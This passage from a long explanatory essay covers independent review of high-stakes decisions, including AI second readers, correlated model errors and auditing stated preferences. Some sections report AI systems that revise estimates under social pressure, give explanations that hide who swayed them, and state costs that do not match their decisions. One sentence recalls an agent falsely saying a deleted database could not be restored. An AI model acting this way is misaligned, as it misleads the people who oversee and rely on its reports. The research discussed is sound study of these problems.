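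People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women. A computer chose at random whether the first reading came from AI or another radiologist, and whether the reviewer was told which. When the first reading was wrong, the reviewer's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that reading came from AI than if it came from a radiologist. Telling reviewers the source of the first reading also raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

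The reviewers had received a summary of the AI system's accuracy and common mistakes, which may explain why they were more sceptical than Dratsch's radiologists. Most of their extra corrections were of false alarms, some of which were easy to spot. They also rejected 13 correct AI findings of cancer. The final decisions were right in 80.8% of cases when AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, because the AI system raised more false alarms than the reviewers could correct. The study came partly from the system's maker, and its sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these rates won't apply directly to ordinary screening.

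Across both kinds of first reading, the reviewers found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and rejected 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%). They were better at correcting a mark than at noticing that one was missing. Similarly, someone reviewing a nursing-home patient's case can question the reasons the software gives for stopping payment, but may not notice that it left out a recent fall.

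Whether a reviewer catches an error also depends on the reviewer's own knowledge. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the benefit. The doctors who gain most from an AI system may therefore struggle to catch its errors.

### When an AI system checks a person

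If a doctor records a judgment before an AI system gives its own, the system can't bias it. The difficulty is choosing between the two judgments when they disagree.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London screening centres. An AI system made by Google, which also employed some of the researchers, replaced the second reader. Pairs of experienced readers arbitrated cases under each centre's usual rules. The combination of human and AI readers was about as accurate as two human readers and needed an estimated 40% less reading time, but it sent 53% more cases to arbitration.

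The arbitrators also discarded many of the AI system's most valuable warnings. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI system together had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that women later discovered between screenings. After arbitration, only 8.8% were still flagged. Experts could later locate the cancer in 84 of the women whose AI flags the arbitrators had rejected. In 36 of these women, the AI system had marked the wrong part of the breast, so the rejection was reasonable. But in 24, it had marked the right place and nothing else.

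Arbitration still had a large benefit. In the AI group, it removed roughly 3,900 false alarms and about 117 correct ones, or 33 false alarms for each cancer missed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a late diagnosis is compared with an unnecessary recall. The missed cancers also show that a second opinion can be correct and still be overruled.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a similar pattern in a live test of AI as an additional reader. The system flagged 1,345 cases for another look. Readers recalled 55 of those women, 11 of whom had cancer. In about 90% of the flagged cases, the extra look took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds. The researchers take this as a sign that readers could assess the AI system's opinion critically and override it quickly. That may be so, but the speed of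 a dismissal doesn't show whether the warning was wrong, and Warren and colleagues' long follow-up suggests that some dismissed warnings might be correct.

In a Swedish trial called MASAI, an AI system decided which mammograms needed a second reader. It sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI reduced reading work by 44%.

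MASAI is the strongest evidence here that people and AI can work well together. But the radiologists could see the system's marks, so the trial doesn't test independent second opinions.

### When one AI system checks another

A second AI system is cheap to run and can read every case. But it may have learned the same mistakes as the first, because developers train different models on similar data with similar methods.

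*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Choosing the two best models on the market may therefore be a poor way to get independent opinions.

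The 60% figure measures how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. It differs from the *r* in the formula above, which depends on how often the models are wrong about the same question. Both affect whether a second opinion catches an error. If two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop treatment, there is only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree.

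Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the choices had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but they clearly had far fewer than 20 separate chances.

Newer work still finds correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not show which one. If 15 judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99% of the time.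 Part of the shortfall may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones, rather than from correlated errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an even higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in other research. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Forecasters who reason well and separately can therefore have strongly correlated errors, so 0.77 shouldn't go into the formula for yes-or-no decisions.

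Some questions also tend to elicit the same wrong answer from every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates this effect from similarity between two particular models. Each model answers each question five times, and the researchers count how often a pair gives the same wrong answer. They then compare this with the rate expected from the pair's error rates and the other models' wrong answers to the same questions. An organisation choosing a second model could use this comparison to avoid pairs that share more errors than question difficulty explains.

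It should also test the pair on its own decisions. Suppose both systems err in 10% of cases, and the second repeats 64 of 100 known errors by the first. If *q* is the share repeated, then

*r* = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

which here is 0.6. This requires a set of cases in which somebody has established the right answer by other means. A third language model can't supply it: Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers stood in for the truth, weaker models looked more accurate than they were, because the judge accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

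A second opinion from a different model isn't necessarily stricter. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied the grading of research papers written by AI agents. When they had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, it passed twice as many as the original judge. They also wrote a program, with no AI model, that checks whether a number in a paper comes from the right experiment. People checked 85 of the claims it certified and agreed with 78. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the genuine claims but accepted about three times as many false attributions. The program certified only about a quarter of the claims, so it can't replace the model. But a check that uses a different method is more likely to make different mistakes.

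The evidence supports having a person judge first, then an AI system, with another person settling disagreements. This saves less labour than AI could, because the first person must do the whole job. Putting the person after the AI system saves more labour but relies on that person resisting the system's suggestion. A second AI system can usefully search every case for errors, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that an irreversible decision is right.

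### Too many cases, too little time

A reader who spends 59 seconds on each mammogram could read about 490 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If a nursing-home file takes ten minutes, the same person could read 48 in a day. If 490 files arrive that day, the reviewer must either read each one less carefully or leave about 440 unread.

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine in a simulation of allocating scarce hospital beds after a disaster. The invented patients came in pairs who were equally ill but differed in one trait, such as nationality or religion. An outcome counted as biased if the agents treated the two patients differently. In half of the 192 runs, the single agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and checked its own decisions. In the other half, four agents assessed patients, three allocated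 beds and two audited the decisions. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model.

Dividing the work among nine agents did not measurably reduce bias, which affected 6.1% of pairs, compared with 6.9% for a single agent. The single agent flagged fewer than 1% of its own decisions, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five rules they were checking. The auditors were copies of the same model, so a separate review by the same model can produce more objections than self-review, though some of those objections may be wrong.

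When the auditors had enough capacity, they reviewed every biased case and caught 81.6% of them. When Arslan limited them to one review per step of simulated time, they reviewed 65.6% of the biased cases and caught 85.7% of those they reviewed. The share of biased outcomes that nobody flagged therefore rose from 18.4% to 43.8%, with no sign that the limit made the reviews themselves worse.

However, the result on quality is weak. The percentages correspond to only 31 of 38 cases and 18 of 21, so a real decline could easily have gone unnoticed. More importantly, each review was a separate request to the model, so the length of the queue couldn't affect it. Human reviewers with a long queue might get tired or skim, so the result shouldn't reassure anyone who runs a busy team of medical directors.

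Arslan also changed the order of the queue so that auditors first saw refusals and decisions whose stated reasons mentioned a protected trait. With the same capacity, coverage of biased cases rose to 91.7%. The share caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, although chance could explain that increase. If reviewers can't read every case, the record should at least distinguish "approved" from "not reviewed", or an unread case will look like one that passed.

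### What the law requires

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such a system might, for example, match a face in a crowd to a watch list. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

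The rule in Article 14(5) does not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For other high-risk systems, including those used in medicine, Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require a second person.

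The word "separately" strengthens the rule somewhat, but it doesn't clearly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's verdict. The Act's preamble says one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. Both people also start from the same suggested match, so the software can lead them into the same error even if they never speak. An organisation that wanted independent checks could hide the first verdict from the second person and mix the suggested match with similar faces.

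California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another competent health professional makes the decision. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on another source's recommendation. Federal law governs private Medicare plans like Frances Walter's, so state laws like these generally don't apply to them.

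These laws prohibit denials that no clinician has looked at. But neither law requires the insurer to hide the software's output until the clinician has reached a view, or sets a minimum review time for each case. UnitedHealth already says in the nH Predict litigation that physicians make its denials, and a signature alone can't show whether that is true. Time-stamped logs could show whether a clinician opened the patient's notes before seeing the software's estimate.

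## How do the decision-maker's stated preferences affect the verdict?

Two reviewers can read the same notes about a patient in a coma, agree that she has a 15% chance of waking up, and still disagree about whether her doctors were right to withdraw life support. One may think it far worse to let a patient die who would have recovered than to keep treating one who would not, while the other sees less of a difference. If the doctors or their hospital have said how they weigh these errors, a reviewer can judge the decision by that stated preference. But knowing the preference may sway the reviewer on questions it has no bearing on, such as whether someone misread a scan.

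### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient will never recover, *W* the cost of wrongly withdrawing treatment, and *C* the cost of wrongly continuing it. As with the donated kidneys, the better choice is the one with the lower expected cost. That cost is (1 − *p*)*W* for withdrawing and *pC* for continuing, so withdrawing is better when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *C*)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, and it depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. If wrongly withdrawing is nine times as bad as wrongly continuing, doctors should withdraw only when *p* is above 0.9. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. For the patient with a 15% chance of waking up, *p* is 0.85. The withdrawal was therefore wrong under the first threshold, where withdrawing has an expected loss of 1.35 and continuing 0.85, but right under the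 second, where the expected losses are 0.6 and 0.85.

People who state a limit as a probability also imply, perhaps without noticing, how much worse they consider one error than the other. A doctor who withdraws treatment only when the chance of recovery is below 1% is treating a wrongful withdrawal as 99 times as bad as a wrongful continuation. With a limit of 5%, the doctor would be treating it as 19 times as bad.

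The choice of ratio can greatly change the error rate. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 withdrawals and finds that *p* was above 0.9 in 700, between 0.8 and 0.9 in 200, and below 0.8 in 100. Then 30% of the withdrawals were wrong if the ratio is nine, but only 10% if it is four.

Doctors can often also wait before deciding. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models making medical diagnoses and treats deferral as a third choice with its own penalty. In the coma example, suppose *W* is 9, *C* is 1 and the penalty for waiting is 0.5. Withdrawing beats waiting only when *p* is above about 0.94, so an auditor who ignored the option to wait would approve some withdrawals that came too early.

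A decision-maker's own preference may also be a bad standard. An insurer could declare that paying for an unnecessary week of care is as bad as refusing a necessary one, which implies refusing care whenever it is more than 50% likely to be unnecessary. Refusing a week that was 60% likely to be unnecessary would follow that rule, but patients could still reasonably object to the rule. The auditor should therefore report separately whether the decision met the stated standard and whether the standard was acceptable. Judging the standard requires an outside source, such as the law, professional guidance or the wishes of the person affected.

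### False beliefs or different values?

If nobody stated a preference, an auditor might try to work it out from past decisions. The difficulty is easiest to see with the threshold rewritten in terms of odds:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *C*

Suppose one doctor judges the odds correctly and considers wrongful withdrawal four times as bad as wrongful continuation. A second doctor considers it nine times as bad but always overestimates the odds against recovery by a factor of 2.25. She withdraws when the odds she perceives exceed nine, which is when the true odds exceed four. The two doctors therefore make the same decision in every case, even though they have different values and only the second has a false belief. Better data might correct her belief but would not resolve their disagreement over values.

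A decision-maker may also value outcomes that the auditor never measured. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail judges and concluded that anyone applying machine predictions to decisions must specify "the scope of payoff functions", meaning which consequences count. For example, a judge may detain a defendant who has threatened a witness, even though the defendant would almost certainly return for trial. If the auditor counts only missed court dates, the detention looks like a prediction error.

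Researchers call this problem omitted payoffs. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from selective labels and from poor proxies, as when a model predicts the cost of a patient's care instead of the patient's medical need. Collecting more outcomes can help with selective labels, but even a complete record of who returned for trial would not show that the judge was worried about a witness.

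A sound decision can look like an error if the audit omits some of the decision-maker's payoffs. Omitted payoffs are also an easy defence for the decision-maker, since almost any odd choice might have served some unmeasured purpose.

### When values can't explain the choice

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether a judge's decisions could have come from someone with accurate beliefs who was pursuing some set of goals. The answer is always yes if every characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's goals, or if the missing outcomes could take any value. An auditor therefore can't find a prediction mistake without making assumptions about both the judge's goals and the missing outcomes.

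The first assumption specifies which characteristics may affect the judge's values and which matter only as signs of risk. Researchers often allow, for example, that prejudice may lead a judge to treat defendants of different races differently, but assume that past missed court dates matter only because they predict future ones. The second assumption limits what the missing outcomes could have been. New York City's courts assign judges to defendants roughly at random, so Rambachan could set those limits by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

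Suppose a judge releases defendants with several missed court dates, and 40% of them fail to return. She detains defendants of the same race with clean records, of whom at most 25% would have failed to return. A judge worried enough about missed court dates to detain the second group would also have detained the first. If a defendant's record matters only as a sign of risk, no way of weighing the release of someone who fails to return against the detention of someone who would have returned explains her decisions.

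Using tests of this kind, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between defendants at predictably low risk and those at predictably high risk. The 20% figure is a minimum because the tests can't catch mistakes that some permitted set of values would explain. The estimate also depends on the assumption about which characteristics affect values, so an auditor who uses the method has to defend that assumption for each kind of decision.

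Preferences also affect Rambachan's conclusions about automation. He estimates that replacing judges with an algorithm only for the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants, where judges make systematic mistakes, would do at least as well as the existing system. Replacing judges entirely could reduce social welfare by up to 25% in the worst case, depending on how heavily one weighs missed court dates against detention.

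### Testing a system for coherence

Auditors can give an AI system hundreds of invented cases and check whether its choices fit together. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, developed a measure of this. It assumes that each option *r* has an expected utility η*ᵣ*, which combines the system's beliefs about what may happen with how much it values each result. The probability of choosing *r* is

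Pr(*r*) = exp(αη*ᵣ*) / Σ*ₛ* exp(αη*ₛ*)

The number α measures how closely a system's choices follow expected utility. When α is zero, the system chooses at random. If two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a system with an α of 10 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a system with an α of 50 picks it more than 99% of the time.

In simulations, Helzner could estimate α well but could barely separate beliefs from values, because a change in one could offset a change in the other, as with the two doctors. Adding gambles with known probabilities should in principle reveal the values, but for the same number of choices, it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%.

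Helzner also tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models sorted insurance claims and chose between gambles on urns while he varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. He detected a systematic effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. He intended this as a demonstration of the method, so it is weak evidence about how coherent language models are in general.

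A high α shows that a system pursues some goal consistently, but the goal may be bad. A system that gave almost no weight to patients' lives could get a perfect score.

### A preference stated too late

Suppose a doctor withdraws treatment when *p* is 0.7 and, once a review begins, says he considers wrongful withdrawal only twice as bad as wrongful continuation. The threshold for withdrawal is then 0.67, so his decision is justified by that standard. In another case, he continues treatment when *p* is 0.95 and tells the reviewers that wrongful withdrawal is 20 times as bad. The threshold is then just above 0.95, so this decision is justified too.

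A person who can choose a new ratio for each case can justify almost any decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a second study of language models. If an agent's values may depend on every detail of a case, one can always define them so that whatever it did was best. The researchers therefore allow values to depend only on the action and the patient's true state.

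Declaring the ratio beforehand removes this freedom. Withdrawing at 0.7 is right only if the ratio is below about 2.3, and continuing at 0.95 is right only if it is at least 19. No single ratio excuses both decisions. For this to work, the organisation has to record three things before the decision:

- The ratio, or the threshold that follows from it.
- The probability, because otherwise the doctor could say later that he had really put it at 0.6 or 0.97.
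- The facts that may change the ratio. A patient's earlier refusal of long-term ventilation might be one of them, while her insurance status should not be.

A vague declaration gives the auditor very little to check a decision against. For example, no decision can violate "We take irreversible harm extremely seriously", because it is compatible with any threshold. A precise declaration can still be self-serving, so the auditor also has to judge the standard itself.

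Sometimes a reason offered after a decision is sincere and even right, because nobody had foreseen the situation. The organisation can then change its rule for future cases. But if the auditor applies the new rule to the old decision, the decision-maker is in effect setting the standard for its own decision after making it.

### Reviewers who know what someone wants

A stated preference should affect which threshold a reviewer applies, but not how the reviewer estimates a patient's chances or judges whether a nurse's warning went unread. Yet a reviewer who learns that a hospital's director considers prolonged treatment cruel may start to rate the patient's chances lower.

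*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) reviews research on similar pressures on financial auditors, who check companies' accounts. In one experiment, auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance when a superior told them to, while pressure from peers had no significant effect. In other research, pressure from the client led auditors to propose smaller corrections, though some proposed larger ones when the pressure was excessive. Intimidation by a client also made auditors more sceptical.

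Psychologists distinguish normative influence, in which people give in because they want approval, from informational influence, in which they treat another person's opinion as evidence. An auditor might reasonably give some weight to the opinion of an experienced superior who has read the file, but the superior's wish for a particular verdict is not evidence about the accounts.

Auditing accounts is very different from reviewing life-support decisions, and the evidence on people is mixed. Still, a hospital that wants an honest review shouldn't let the reviewer's boss say which answer they prefer before the review.

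### AI agents under social pressure

Wang tested whether language models give in to the same pressures. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for losses such as unpaid bills. In one case, management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9–2.0 million.

After the model gave its estimate, it received a message saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low, with no new evidence. That person was the engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge), a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). A neutral message asked the model to confirm or revise its answer, to show how much estimates drift without pressure. The test covered 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting and six cases, and produced 9,050 follow-up answers.

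The table shows the average change for five of the 12, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the middle of the team's expected range. A minus sign means the estimate moved towards management's figure. In the example above, a change of 10% is $110,000.

| Model | Partner: "too high" | Partner: "too low" | CFO: "too high" | CFO: "too low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
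| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 | +30 | −12 | +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | −59 | +77 | +3 | +71 |

The partner's disagreement moved the average estimate significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. After correction for multiple tests, the counts were eight for the partner, three for the colleague and six for the outside reviewer. The CFO's view that an estimate was too high never led any GPT-6 model, Opus or Sonnet to lower it. Most of these models therefore treated the person with a stake in the result as unreliable, but several moved their estimates toward the views of people without a stake.

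Some of these changes are as large as those that real evidence produced. In the half of first-round trials where management supplied three supporting documents, Sonnet's estimates were 44 points closer to management's figure than in the other half, and estimates from Gemma with reasoning were 58 points closer. The partner's claim that the estimate was too high, made without evidence, moved Gemma's estimates by about as much.

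The GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious estimate, so an organisation whose reviewers only ask whether a figure is too low would steadily push these models in one direction. In life-support decisions, it isn't even obvious which direction is cautious, because a reviewer could be trying to avoid either a premature death or months of pointless suffering.

Wang also added career hints to some messages. The partner mentioned that the associate was the favourite for promotion, or the CFO mentioned a job opening and praised the associate's work. Compared with messages of similar length containing small talk, the hints reduced movement towards the challenger's view by 5.8 points. Some of this reduction may be due to praise, since an earlier version of the small talk that praised the associate's work also made models less likely to give way. The hints also raised the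 share of answers referring the matter to a superior by 41 percentage points and the share naming a threat to independence by 59. Opus always named the CFO's job hint as a threat but never named the partner's promotion hint as one.

The experiment covers one task at one fictional company. The cases have no correct answer, so Wang could measure only how far the estimates moved. The challengers also stated which verdict they wanted, without saying how they weighed the two kinds of error. The results still matter for second opinions, because if a doctor tells an AI reviewer what she thinks and the system then agrees with her, the second opinion in the file may only repeat hers. Wang suggests instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested whether this works.

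### Do AI systems know their own preferences?

An auditor can ask an AI system how it weighs one error against another. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* tested whether models' answers match their decisions. Yamin and colleagues drew cases of possible heart disease and diabetes from public patient datasets, and cases of feverish children and crying infants from statistical models specified by clinicians. For each case, a model separately gave a probability of illness and chose to label the patient ill, label the patient not ill, or defer. The researchers then calculated which weighting of the errors best explained the model's decisions (its revealed preferences) and compared it with the weighting the model reported.

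The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, gave the decision that the model actually made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |

When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its statements about how bad each error would be matched its decisions less often than a random pick among the three options, which would match a third of the time. The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient didn't reliably make their answers more accurate.

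The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. For Llama the advantage was small, and it almost disappeared when the model reported its costs for each specific patient. But errors in the models' probabilities probably don't explain the mismatch. When the researchers shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical fitted cost ratio changed by at most 2.5%.

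Telling a model which preferences to adopt also worked only partly. When the prompt specified how bad each error would be, the models' decisions usually shifted in the right direction, but many shifted too little or too much, and a minority went the wrong way. Even supplying a probability of illness changed the preferences revealed by the models' decisions, which showed a stronger preference against deferring although nobody had told the models that deferring was undesirable. A hospital that writes "wrongful withdrawal is nine times as bad" into a system's instructions therefore still has to check that the system behaves accordingly.

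Stated probabilities were more trustworthy in the same kinds of cases. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues reasoned that if a model reports everything it believes about a patient's risk, an observer who knows the stated probability shouldn't predict illness any better after learning the model's decision. All 16 combinations of model and disease failed this test, so the decisions reflected some information that the stated probabilities left out. But the gap was often small. Learning the decision reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama.

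Passing such a test wouldn't prove a model was honest, because a sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match. These models are also all at least a generation old, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests on the system under review.

### Can written reasons be trusted?

An AI system's written explanation of a decision may omit what changed the decision. When models in Wang's experiment revised an estimate, their explanations usually derived the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority mentioned the person who had objected. An auditor who read only the final explanation would see a careful calculation and not know that anyone had objected. Wang therefore recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every challenge.

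Wang also cites a 2026 study which found that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to end up agreeing with a user who is wrong, but when they still do, it can hide the error behind flawed justifications. So longer explanations may come with better decisions and still be poor evidence of why a model made a particular decision.

People's explanations, like those of AI systems, can leave out what influenced their judgment. The supervisors in Rotterdam who marked trainees down after a bad outcome wrote comments almost entirely about the trainees' process. An AI system's explanation can also be false, as when the Replit agent said nobody could restore the deleted database.

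Such accounts are still useful, because an auditor often can't separate a system's beliefs from its values by looking at its choices alone, and the system's explanation may point to a reason the auditor hadn't considered. The auditor should test the predictions that follow from an account. For example, if a system says that wrongful withdrawal is nine times as bad as wrongful continuation, it should almost never recommend withdrawal when its own recorded probability that withdrawal is right is below 0.9. If it recommended withdrawal in 40 of 100 cases where that probability was between 0.8 and 0.9, the stated ratio doesn't describe its behavior.

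An auditor can test a written reason in a similar way. If the system's stated reason for recommending withdrawal is a brain scan, the auditor can rerun the case with a normal scan. If the recommendation stays the same, the scan probably wasn't decisive, although several other findings could each have been enough on its own. The explanation then deserves less weight than the logs, the pattern of past decisions and the repeated runs.

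### A test for the reviewers

An organisation can also measure whether stated preferences are distorting its reviews. It prepares three versions of the same case file, identical except for the decision-maker's statement:

- In the first, the statement stays: "We consider wrongful withdrawal nine times as bad as wrongful continuation."
- In the second, a neutral sentence of similar length replaces it. Wang's results show why length matters, since even small talk about a meeting room made models less likely to change their estimates.
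- In the third, the statement is reversed, so that wrongful continuation is nine times as bad.

Each reviewer gets one version at random and never sees the others. An AI reviewer gets a fresh session for each review. The reviewer first answers factual questions about how likely recovery was, whether anyone missed a warning, and whether the record was complete. The average answers should be the same for all three versions. If reviewers put the chance of recovery at 10% with the original statement and 5% with the reversed one, the statement is influencing their view of the facts.

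Next, the reviewers judge the decision by a threshold that the auditor supplies, such as 0.9, regardless of what is in the file. Their verdicts should again be the same on average. Suppose they approve 50% of withdrawals with the neutral sentence, 40% with the original statement and 60% with the reversed one. The decision-maker's stated preference is then shifting the approval rate by ten percentage points in each direction, although the reviewers had instructions to ignore it.

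Finally, the organisation can ask a separate group to apply the preference stated in the file. Some verdicts should now change with the statement. The original gives a threshold of 0.9 and the reversed version gives 0.1, so a withdrawal at 0.5 is wrong under the original and right under the reversed version. But a withdrawal at 0.95 is right under both, and one at 0.05 is wrong under both. If verdicts on those two cases change, reviewers are responding to the statement's tone rather than its threshold.

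To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 50% to 40%, the test needs nearly 390 independent verdicts on each version, but it needs only about 93 to detect a fall to 30%. An AI reviewer can easily produce that many, but a hospital would struggle to get them from doctors. The hospital could instead have its doctors record the factual answers before they see the statement, and have someone else apply the declared threshold to those answers.

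## When should review come before the act?

A review before the act can prevent a loss that a later review couldn't repair, but it takes time and may block a correct decision. An organisation that makes thousands of decisions a day can't check each one carefully, so it has to choose which ones to review before acting.

### A simple rule

The choice depends on five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the decision is wrong.
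- *d* is the share of wrong decisions that the review catches in time.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong decision that nobody corrects.
- *R* is the part of that loss that a later correction would recover.
- *c* is the extra cost of reviewing before the act, including the harm from delay and false alarms.

If the organisation acts at once, its expected loss is *q*(*L* − *R*). If it reviews first, only a share 1 − *d* of the errors gets through, so the expected loss is *q*(1 − *d*)(*L* − *R*) + *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that reviewing first is better when

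*q*·*d*·(*L* − *R*) > *c*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of decisions are wrong, review catches 60% of them, an uncorrected error costs $100,000, and reviewing first costs $500 per decision. If a later correction would recover nothing, reviewing first prevents an average loss of $1,200 per decision and is worth doing. If a later correction would recover $90,000, reviewing first prevents an average loss of only $120 and isn't worth the $500. Reviewing first is worthwhile when a later correction would recover less than about $58,000.

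*R* is easy to overestimate, because a correction recovers nothing unless somebody notices the error. If the $90,000 is available but only one mistake in ten is noticed, *R* averages $9,000, and reviewing first prevents a loss of $1,092. If the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case are right that very few patients appealed, an insurer can't treat its refusals as recoverable just because patients can appeal.

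People can underestimate *c* just as easily. Suppose the $500 covers only the reviewer's time and the delay, but the review also blocks 5% of right decisions, and each blocked decision costs $20,000. That adds an average of $980 per decision and brings *c* to $1,480. At that cost, reviewing first does more harm than good, even if no error is recoverable.

*d* should come from tests of the same reviewer in the same role, because in the ReplayRCA experiments one model was worse at preventing failures than at explaining them afterwards. *d* is lower if the reviewer tends to repeat the first judge's mistakes. The organisation may not know *q* either. In the example with no recovery, review is worthwhile if *q* is above about 0.8%, and finding no errors in a sample of 300 past decisions can't rule out an error rate of 1%.

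The rule also depends on some strong assumptions. It puts money, pain and deaths on one scale, which somebody has to choose and defend. It uses averages, so it overstates the benefit of review if reviewers catch minor errors and miss the catastrophic ones. It also treats *d* as constant, however many cases the reviewers get.

An auditor should also include everyone's losses in the calculation. An insurer pays for the review, but the patient bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal, so an insurer that counted only its own costs would review too little.

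### The value of waiting

A reviewer can use only the information available at the time, but waiting may produce new information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed how this affects the decision of when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards.

Suppose a dam would flood a valley. The dam is worth $60 million if work starts now and $50 million if it starts next year. The valley, if preserved, is worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal chances, and a survey will show which within a year. Waiting for the survey is worth $75 million on average, because the decision-maker can then preserve the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam, worth $50 million by then, if it isn't. Building now is worth only $60 million, and deciding now to preserve the valley is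 worth $50 million on average.

Without the survey, waiting would be worth only $50 million, so the chance to learn before committing, which economists call the quasi-option value, is worth $25 million. This value depends on the decision being irreversible. If the builder could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, there would be no reason to wait. The example compares only averages, so the result doesn't require the builder to dislike risk.

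The same reasoning applies to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Some who recover take days to wake up, so doctors who wait may learn something that a second opinion on the first day could not have revealed. But waiting is worthwhile only if new information is likely to arrive and could change the decision. Waiting a week adds little if nobody repeats the tests or examines the patient during that time.

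### When waiting does the damage

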